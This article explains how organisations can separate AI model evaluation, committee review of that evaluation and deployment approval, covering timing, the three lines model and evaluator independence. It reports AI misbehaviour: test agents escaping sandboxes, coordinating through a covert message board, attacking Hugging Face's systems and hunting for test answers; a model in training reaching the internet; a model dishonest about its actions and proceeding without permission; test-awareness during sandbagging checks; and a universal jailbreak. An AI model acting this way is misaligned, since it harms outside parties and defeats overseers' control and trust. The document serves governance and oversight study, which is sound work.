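# Separating model evaluation from deployment approval: how a committee reviews whether an evaluation was adequate and independent

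## Who evaluates a model, who reviews the evaluation and who approves deployment?

Model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the protections around it work. Deployment approval is the decision to use the model, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment). Between the two, someone has to judge whether the evaluation is good enough to rely on. One person can do all three jobs, but organisations have reason to split them when a mistake would be more serious, because the people who built a model usually want to see it released and the people who tested it are poorly placed to judge their own tests.

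The building team trains the model. The evaluator, who may work for the same company or for an outside body, tests the model and writes a report covering what was tested, how, the results and the limits of the evaluation. The review committee reads the report and judges whether the evaluation was adequate and independent. An evaluation is adequate if it can reveal the problems that matter to the deployment decision, and independent if the building team has no control over the evaluator's tests, reporting, pay or career. The approver, a person or a body, decides whether to deploy the model.

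Committees of this kind exist in different types of organizations. In an AI company, senior staff from safety, security and research may review a new model's test results before its release. In a bank, a model risk committee may review the validators' findings on a new credit model, though the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not prescribe a committee. That guidance also excludes generative AI from its scope. In a public agency, a governance board may review the tests of a system that will help caseworkers decide on benefits.

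### From the building team to the approver

In a hypothetical case, a team builds a coding assistant that can also run commands on a computer. The team picks a checkpoint, a version saved during training, as the candidate for release. It gives the evaluator access to that checkpoint and describes the intended users and the tools the model will have. Ideally it also provides a version with few or no safeguards (the filters, monitors, refusals and access limits in or around a model), so the evaluator can see what the model would do for someone who got past them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes such access for outside evaluators once a model is on the market, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

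The company that builds a model may also give evaluators little time to test it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

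The evaluator's product is the report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what decision makers need to find in one:

- the claim that the evaluator set out to test, and enough about the tasks to show what skill or failure they bring out
- the exact system under test, including its tools, its safeguards and its harness (the prompts, memory and control software through which the model runs)
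- the budget of attempts, time and computing
- the methods of elicitation, which is the effort to draw out the strongest performance the model can produce
- the checks for anything that could have distorted the score.

A bare score, with none of this attached, gives a committee almost nothing to review.

Someone then tables the report, which here means formally putting it before a committee for consideration. In American usage, "tabling" an item can mean postponing it, so an international company that records a report as "tabled" in its minutes should say which meaning it intends.

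The committee may question the evaluator, ask for further tests, or accept the report as evidence for some claims but not others. It then passes the report to the approver with a judgement of how far the approver can rely on it. The approver can release the model, release it to a limited group, require stronger safeguards, or refuse to release it.

A model is often evaluated more than once. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before developers decide on release. Each fix changes the model, so if the building team retrains the coding assistant after the evaluator has finished, the report describes an earlier version than the one proposed for deployment. The committee then needs to know which of the old results still hold.

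### What evaluators measure

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator tests which tasks the model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get them done. For the coding assistant, the evaluator might build a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in the model completes without help.

Specialists often call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way its propensity. A model may be able to do something but never do it unprompted, or do it only when it expects to gain. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its deployment. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also found clear signs that the model had identified the situation as an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison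 samples. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model generally behaves when the model appears to think it is being tested.

Safeguard tests examine how well a model's protections withstand attack. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that made the model produce forbidden material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

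A committee can infer little about the other measures from a good result on one of them. The coding assistant might be excellent at breaking into networks, show no tendency to do so unasked, and have safeguards that any user can bypass by repeating the request. Advice on reporting results also covers these measures unevenly. OpenAI's playbook covers capability and safeguards but explicitly leaves open how outside evaluators should test behaviour. Some evaluators also examine a company's safety procedures, but that is closer to auditing an organisation than to testing a model.

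Evaluating a model is only one part of assessing its risks. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether evidence supports a conclusion, which can also draw on documents, interviews and reviews of process. The European Commission makes a similar distinction. Under its chapter, a company analysing a serious risk has to do five things: evaluate the model; gather information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and expert views; work out how the harm could come about; estimate how likely and how severe it would be, using a number or a word such as "moderate"; and keep monitoring after release.

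The difference matters because a test score omits much of what determines risk. If the coding assistant completes the simulated break-in, the risk depends on who will have access to it, whether attackers already have tools as good, how well defended the real targets are, and how quickly the company would notice misuse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are very informative beyond the specific settings of the test. The evaluator's numbers are not enough on their own, so somebody has to argue from them to a conclusion about risk in actual use.

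### Relying on the evidence and deciding to deploy

The committee judges from the evidence whether it can rely on the evaluation. It wants to know whether the evaluator tested the right version, tried hard enough, scored the answers properly and reported everything that mattered. Its answer should not depend on how much money the model would earn the company.

To decide whether to deploy a model, the approver has to look beyond the evaluation results and weigh what users would gain, what would be lost by delaying, what could go wrong, who would bear the harm and how much risk is acceptable. Two people can agree with everything in the evaluation report and still disagree about deployment because they would accept different levels of risk for the same benefit.

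A sound evaluation can lead the approver to refuse deployment. For example, the evaluator might give the coding assistant good tools and a generous budget, read the transcripts by hand, and find that the model breaks into 14 of 20 test networks and that its safeguards fail within a day of determined attack. If the committee concludes that this work is excellent, the approver can rely on that conclusion and refuse to release the model.

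A second evaluator might run the same model through a harness that loses the earlier steps of a task once the record grows long. If the model then breaks into one network out of 20, the evaluator may report that its hacking ability is low. Everyone who wants a release will like this report, but the committee should decline to rely on it because the harness may have caused the failures. OpenAI observed a similar effect with GPT-5.5, which did better in simulated networks when the harness preserved the relevant context over long runs.

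In the second case, the committee has found that nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. An approver might still go ahead, say with a few dozen users and close monitoring, as long as everyone involved understands that the decision does not rest on the evaluation. US bank supervisors allow something similar. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier, with limits on its use, closer monitoring and a warning to those affected.

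The European Commission likewise has companies determine whether the risks are acceptable and then decide, on that basis, whether to proceed. A company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to. It could find the coding assistant's risks acceptable and still drop the assistant because it would cost too much to run.

The committee and the approver cannot work entirely separately. The committee has to know the proposed deployment to judge whether an evaluation is adequate, because tests that would support a trial among fifty employees may be far too limited for a public release. It can ignore how much the company wants the release. The approver has to know how uncertain the evidence is, because the Commission's chapter includes a safety margin in the judgement of acceptable risk, partly to allow for evaluators who failed to draw out everything the model could do.

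### The three lines model

Many companies assign jobs like these using the three lines model, which sets out who is responsible for a risk and who checks on them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. It made a further revision on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026).

The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product. They own its risks, meaning they manage them day to day and answer for them. The second line consists of specialists in fields such as risk, compliance and security. They advise the first line and monitor and challenge its work (bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge"). The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and checks whether everyone else is managing risk effectively. The board oversees all three lines, and outside firms can provide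 additional assurance.

In its 2020 paper, the IIA stressed that all the roles operate at the same time. The line numbers are therefore not steps in a sequence, and a model does not move from one line to the next when it goes from evaluator to committee. The IIA wrote for organisations of every kind, so deciding who fills each role in AI evaluation takes some judgement. The European Commission's division of responsibilities is similar to the three lines and helps with this.

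| Role | Place in the three lines model | Nearest responsibility in the European Commission's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Building team | First line | Ownership of the risk, under a head of research or product |
| Evaluator on the company's staff | Second line, or first line if the evaluator answers to the building team's managers | Support and monitoring, under an executive who does not run research or product |
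| Outside evaluator | External assurance provider | External assurance |
| Review committee of executives and staff | Second line | Support and monitoring |
| Review committee of the board | Governing body | Oversight |
| Approver | Usually management in the first line | Ownership of the risk |
| Internal audit | Third line | Internal assurance |

An evaluator on the company's own staff is hard to place in this division of roles. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) put risk management and legal teams in the second line. Schuett thought that AI companies should arguably not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and governance teams, whose members rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. Yet the people able to test an advanced model are likely to be on the technical safety team. A company that follows Schuett's advice therefore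 needs risk managers who can closely question tests they did not run.

The review committee's independence and knowledge depend on who sits on it. A committee of executives can challenge the team building the model, but the IIA described second line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A board committee is more independent but knows less. As Schuett points out, non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, which is why internal audit reports directly to the board.

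Internal audit should not take part in the approval. Its independence depends on making no management decisions and giving no assurance about work for which it was recently responsible. An audit unit that had voted to release the coding assistant could hardly check six months later whether the release process was sound. Likewise, a review committee that also approves deployment shares ownership of the risk, so someone else has to check the quality of its review.

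It is unclear how much protection the arrangement gives. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the 2026 wording of the second line is broad enough to include finance, information security and much else, and he doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. I don't expect the labels alone to have much effect either.

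Schuett also reports the criticism that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. When an AI model is evaluated, the team building it can decide which version the evaluator receives, with what access and for how long.

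## Why should the committee see the report before deployment is decided?

The building team often influences the schedule as well, and even a sound report can change only the decisions that are still open when it arrives. Suppose the evaluator finds that the coding assistant sometimes deletes files users wanted to keep. The approver can delay, limit or cancel the launch if the report arrives before release. If it arrives six weeks after release, the company can only patch the model and apologise. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't take the model back, because anyone can copy the weights and run them.

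Deployment decisions also tend to be settled before anyone formally makes them. Once a company has announced a launch date and signed up customers, delaying the model costs more, and the approver has good reason to count that cost. The money already spent on training should not count, because no decision can recover it, but people tend to count it anyway. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer described an experiment in which a theatre charged some season-ticket buyers full price and gave others, chosen at random, a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. An approver who has put a year and a large budget into a model may similarly be inclined to dismiss a late finding as a fluke.

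### What a report is worth

An invented example shows why timing matters. A model has a 5% chance of containing a severe flaw. Deploying it with the flaw would cause a loss of 100 units, and holding it back to fix the flaw would cause a loss of 8. Without a report, deploying has an expected loss of 5 (5% of 100) and holding back has a certain loss of 8, so the best choice is to deploy.

Now suppose the approver receives a report on a test before deciding. The test catches 80% of severe flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If it raises an alarm, the company holds the model and fixes any flaw. Otherwise, the company deploys the model. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches 30% of severe flaws and has the same false alarm rate.

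| What happens | Cost | Chance with the 80% test | Expected loss | Chance with the 30% test | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches a flaw and the company holds the model | 8 | 4% | 0.32 | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| The test misses a flaw and the company deploys | 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 3.5% | 3.50 |
| The test raises a false alarm and the company holds a sound model | 8 | 9.5% | 0.76 | 9.5% | 0.76 |
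| A sound model passes and the company deploys | 0 | 85.5% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.08 | 100% | 4.38 |

The stronger test cuts the expected loss from 5 to 2.08, while the weaker one cuts it only to 4.38. A clean result lowers the chance of a severe flaw from 5% to about 1.2% after the stronger test, but only to about 3.9% after the weaker one. A committee that hears only that the model passed can't tell which test it passed, so it needs to read the report.

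If the report arrives after an irreversible release, the expected loss is still 5 however good the test was, and the company has also paid for the test. If the company can withdraw the model, but half the harm from a flaw has already happened when the report arrives, the expected loss with the stronger test is 4.08, and the delay has removed about two-thirds of the report's value.

Even a report that arrives on time can be useless to the approver if the company has already announced a launch date. After an alarm from the stronger test, the chance of a severe flaw is 29.6%, so deploying has an expected loss of 29.6, far more than the loss of 8 from holding the model. If announcements and contracts have raised the loss from holding to 30, deploying has the lower expected loss even after an alarm, and the approver would deploy whatever the test found. The committee should therefore have the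 report before the company sets a public date, which may be weeks before the launch.

Real committees don't know these probabilities. The share of flaws that a test would catch is especially hard to estimate, and estimating it is much of the work of judging whether an evaluation was adequate.

### Late and bypassed reviews

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the tests in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that they had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the independent directors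 on OpenAI's own board learned of the unapproved tests only when an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway.

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, but under pressure. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. The testers may have finished everything on their list, but the early invitations suggest that few people expected the results to change the launch date.

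Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short public document on a model and its tests, until mid-April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. If the testing was done before release, Google's own reviewers may have had everything they needed in time, but businesses deciding whether to build on the model did not.

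The Indian tests and the Gemini release both raised the question of what counts as a deployment. A company that calls a release experimental or a small test may believe its usual rules don't yet apply, even though members of the public are already using the model. A review rule is harder to avoid if it depends on who can use the model and what the model can access, rather than on what the company calls the release.

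By contrast, OpenAI found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra while it could still hold the model back, and it scrapped the release in September 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the model back, because the predecessor had been out for less than a month and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

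### Two rules on timing

Under section 2399 of title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon may not take a major weapons programme beyond low-rate initial production, the early stage in which a factory builds limited numbers, until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress have received the report. The director must say whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director does the same job as the review committee, and someone else decides whether to expand production.

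The statute lets the department go ahead after an unfavourable report, but not before the director has reported, and Congress will know what the director found. If the department wants to use a weapon in operations before the full-rate decision, the director has to report as soon as practicable.

The rule is weaker if it applies only after a system is already in wide use. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, after the director's report, as the law required. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered more than 900 aircraft under the "low-rate" label, and air forces had long since committed to the plane. An AI company could end up in the same position if it required a report before "general availability" but first released a preview to millions of users.

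US bank supervisors take a looser approach. Under guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, validation generally comes before first use, except in the urgent cases described earlier. The timing also varies with the model's purpose and with how often and how much the bank changes it. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

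The exception for urgent needs would be useful to an AI company. A security team might need the coding assistant immediately to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and waiting three weeks for a full evaluation could do more harm than a few days of supervised use. But the guidance sets no deadline for a bank to complete the postponed validation. A committee that adopts the exception should probably add one, because otherwise a temporary permission could continue indefinitely.

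### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym and had switched off some safeguards to do so. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through a shared package server called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used that server as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where some of them searched for answers to their test tasks.

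Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

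In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The incident harmed another company while the model was still officially a research project. A committee that met only to approve public releases would not have reviewed it.

The decisions that might have prevented the harm were about whether to keep testing, and OpenAI's chronology shows several of them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the server out, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level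 control of it. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Some staff had seen the board weeks earlier, but the finding did not reach the people who decided to resume. A written report to those people before 7 July might have changed the decision, or it might have made no difference, since the staff who knew about the board in June had let the run continue. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

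Evidence from training had also gone unread. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission more often as the run went on. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A committee reviewing the test plan could have asked what the agents would do with a task they couldn't solve, and whether anyone had checked how they behaved in training.

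The incident also complicates the advice to test before deciding. A company can't use the results of a dangerous test to decide whether the test is safe to run, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as the behaviour of smaller or earlier models and attempts to break the sandbox. After the incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

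### Decisions before public release

A committee can't review everything, and it would soon stop reading carefully if it tried. Banks sort their models by what the Federal Reserve calls materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and how much business decisions rely on it. Low-materiality models may need little more than a place on a list and some monitoring. For AI models, a workable test is whether a decision could expose people or systems to harm that the company would struggle to undo. Changing the coding assistant's greeting wouldn't meet that test, but giving the assistant the password to a production server would, even if only one engineer will use it.

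Internal deployment often meets it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and this explanation can also inform decisions about internal use. Staff may run only a few copies of the coding assistant, but those copies can reach things that customers' copies cannot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can give internally deployed models access to company chat, code and infrastructure. Protection can also be weaker inside a company than outside it. OpenAI concluded that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

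Company policies have been slow to cover risks that arise before a model is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" level of capability. It requires safeguards during development, regardless of any plan to deploy, only at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU laws in mind, covers models in external use but only some of the risks from models in internal use. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the older frameworks concentrated on finished models.

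By November 2026, OpenAI had moved the first checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life cycle into research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. Each step gives the model more access, so each decision needs different evidence. In research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's behaviour. When employees start using the model for practical work, safety depends more on the model's own alignment, so a report showing only that the sandbox contained the model would not support a decision to deploy it internally.

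#### Large training runs

A large training run can create new abilities in a model that already has tools, so starting or continuing one is the same kind of decision as deployment. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

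Under the proposal, as the journalist 卜 summarises it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes an "objection report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to act on a plan for pausing every affected run. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in June, the discovery that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network would have been a strong candidate for a pause.

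The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. Reviewers also can't anticipate everything when they approve a run. On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. A monitoring model had spotted the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company has since built a central control that can stop a research task within 35 seconds, and requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent. For a training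 run that lasts weeks, monitoring matters at least as much as the first approval, because most of the evidence about the run appears after it has begun.

#### Staged access

A company can also release a model in stages, first to its staff, then to a few hundred customers and finally to everyone. This keeps later decisions open while evidence comes in, and it limits the harm if the first decision was wrong. It works only if someone reports on each stage before the next begins, and the company uses that report, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide whether to continue.

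Early stages can also miss rare failures. Suppose the coding assistant destroys a user's data in one session out of 10,000. If fifty employees each use it 20 times, the company has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A million sessions after public release would produce about 100 failures. The trial is good at exposing common problems, but the committee still needs deliberate tests for rare and severe ones, and for attacks, since the fifty employees are unlikely to include attackers. Publishing a model's weights can't be staged this way, because anyone who receives a copy can pass it on.

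#### Changes after the tested checkpoint

Developers retrain models before release and keep changing the product afterwards. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically provide for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives examples of changes after release that could justify another evaluation: a major model update, a new tool such as web search, fine-tuning (further training) for a specialised field, or a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. Outside events can also justify one, such as the release of another developer's software that may let users get more out of an unchanged model.

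The building team could give the committee a list of every difference between the tested version and the one proposed for release. The evaluator could then repeat the tests that those differences might affect, along with a sample of the others in case the team has misjudged, because repeating the whole evaluation after every change would be wasteful. If the coding assistant gains web search, its hacking tests need repeating because it can now look up known weaknesses, but they don't need repeating just because its interface has a new colour scheme. The Federal Reserve applies similar reasoning in its guidance on extending a bank's model to a new use, and suggests that the bank consider further analysis of that use and review its existing controls.

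### The cost of waiting

All of this takes time, and some of the burden falls on people who would have benefited from the model. If the coding assistant could help hospitals repair weaknesses in their software, each week of delay leaves them exposed for another week. A committee can easily overlook this harm because nobody files an incident report when a benefit arrives late.

Reviews and safeguards also use company resources. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says stronger security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) expects longer waits between releases for businesses and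 consumers.

In the invented example, the stronger test reduced the expected loss by 2.92, so the company should wait for that report only if waiting adds less than 2.92 to the loss. If each week of delay adds 1, the company should wait almost three weeks at most for the stronger test and less than a week for the weaker one, which reduces the loss by only 0.62. Waiting the AEF-1 standard's 20 business days, or four weeks, would add 4, which is more than either test saves. The objection then holds if the company has nothing else to do while it waits. In practice the evaluator can begin on an earlier checkpoint while the developers finish the product, then run a shorter set of tests on the final version. Only the time this adds to the schedule counts as delay, and that may be a few days.

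The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a severe flaw causes losses of 100, of which 80 fall on other people and 20 on the company. After an alarm from the stronger test, the company's expected loss from deploying is 5.9 (29.6% of 20), less than the 8 it loses by holding the model. A company that counts only its own losses would ignore the alarm and see any wait for the report as wasted time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a related accusation in a lawsuit by California's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. An approver who objects that waiting is too expensive should therefore be able to say who would bear the losses from a mistake.

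Competition makes the objection harder to answer. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and if the rival is also less careful, the public may end up with the more dangerous product. President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, saying that the US has to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also argued for continued rapid development. Altman accepts that OpenAI could move faster without its safety cases and monitoring, but he thinks they are worth the delay and rejects competitive pressure as an excuse for recklessness.

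OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by AiNews, nevertheless allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If attackers can already use an equally capable model from a rival, OpenAI's release adds less danger than it otherwise would. This may change the approver's decision, but the approver still needs to read the evaluation report first. Judging whether the two models are equally capable, and how much danger a second one would add, requires an evaluation of OpenAI's model and some evidence about the rival's.

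## What makes an evaluation independent of the team that built the model?

A company that hopes to show its model is no more dangerous than a rival's has an obvious interest in what the evaluation finds. That interest can affect the result even if the evaluators are honest. While testing the coding assistant, an evaluator makes dozens of small decisions, such as whether to blame a failed run on the model or on the test software, and when to stop looking for a better prompt. Few of these appear in the report, so the committee needs to know who could have influenced them.

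Software engineers have a standard for a similar problem. IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers how to check that software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. It divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software. They work out for themselves what problem it has to solve, and use their own tests and tools where they can.
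- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation, decide what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. If the coding assistant's builders pay a security firm from their own budget to evaluate it, the firm may have technical independence but has no financial independence. A charity-funded laboratory that only reruns the builders' tests is financially independent of them but lacks technical independence.

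The term "embedded" can cause confusion. In IEEE 1012, it refers to checkers who are the developer's own employees and work alongside the development team, which is the least independent arrangement the standard describes. AI companies use it for outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### What the committee can check

The three parts are too broad to ask evaluators about directly. A committee can instead ask who chooses the tests, who the evaluators report to, who pays them and can end their contract, who edits the report, what personal stakes the evaluators hold, and whether they can reach the board.

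A team that chooses the tests for its own model can pick ones the model will pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors define their own measures and criteria for success and remain free to widen the inquiry as problems emerge. They also propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the auditors' test questions without consent. If the coding assistant's builders have already seen the 20 test networks, a good result may show only that they prepared for those 20.

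An organisation chart shows whether an evaluator reports to the manager who runs the launch. An evaluator who does depends on that manager for staff, promotion and a good annual review. US bank supervisors give this as an example of a conflict of interest: the incentives of the group that develops a model may differ from those of the group that validates it.

Financial independence is harder to secure. A company can agree to pay the same fee whatever the result, but the evaluator may still fear losing the next contract if its report is unwelcome. In other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many companies building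 the most advanced models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could also take other kinds of work.

An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if it does other paid work for the same client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

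The company usually sees a draft report before anyone else, with good reason, since it may spot factual errors or passages that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose letting it correct mistakes and add context at set points, with its objections on record. A committee can check how the company's review affected the report by asking for the first draft along with the final one. If "the model broke into 14 of 20 networks" has become "the model showed some ability in simulated settings", the committee should ask who wanted the change.

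Personal stakes are common because many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. They may hold shares they can't sell quickly, since many of these companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Recent employees could still help with a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.

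Direct access to the board matters most when the executive who receives the report also wants to launch the model. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the unapproved tests in India from an employee in a hallway. An evaluator who met regularly with the board, without executives present, wouldn't have to rely on chance to reach the directors.

### Six arrangements

The table lists six common ways organisations combine these parts, ordered by their distance from the team that built the model, and shows who usually holds control in each.

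| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the tests | Who can stop the work | Who usually hears the findings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building team | The builders | The builders' manager | The builders |
| A separate internal team | The evaluators | An executive, who may also want the launch | That executive |
| An internal team with its own line to the board | The evaluators | An executive, but the board will hear of it | Executives and the board |
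| A paid outside firm | The firm, within its contract | The company | The company |
| An outside body funded elsewhere | The evaluators | The funder, or the company by withdrawing access | Depends on the access agreement |
| A government institute | The institute | The government, or the company if access is voluntary | The company and the government |

The team that built the model knows it best and can test it every day. Its results are useful evidence, and it can find most ordinary faults more easily than anyone else could. But its members would have to criticise choices they have spent months on.

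A separate internal team brings a fresh perspective and keeps access to logs, code and colleagues. It knows less than the builders about how the model was developed, and its members still have the same employer and perhaps the same kind of shares. If the team can report directly to the board, it can bypass an executive who withholds bad news. This arrangement costs the company little, but it doesn't help much if the directors don't understand what the team tells them.

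People disagree about whether an internal team can ever count as independent. Brundage and colleagues think that even an internal audit department with some separation from the product teams can't provide credible assurance on its own. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, accepts internal assessors for open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the company's main assessments. Which position makes sense depends on who is reading the evaluation. A company's own committee can question the internal team, inspect its logs and learn over the years whether to trust it, while a customer or regulator can do very little of this.

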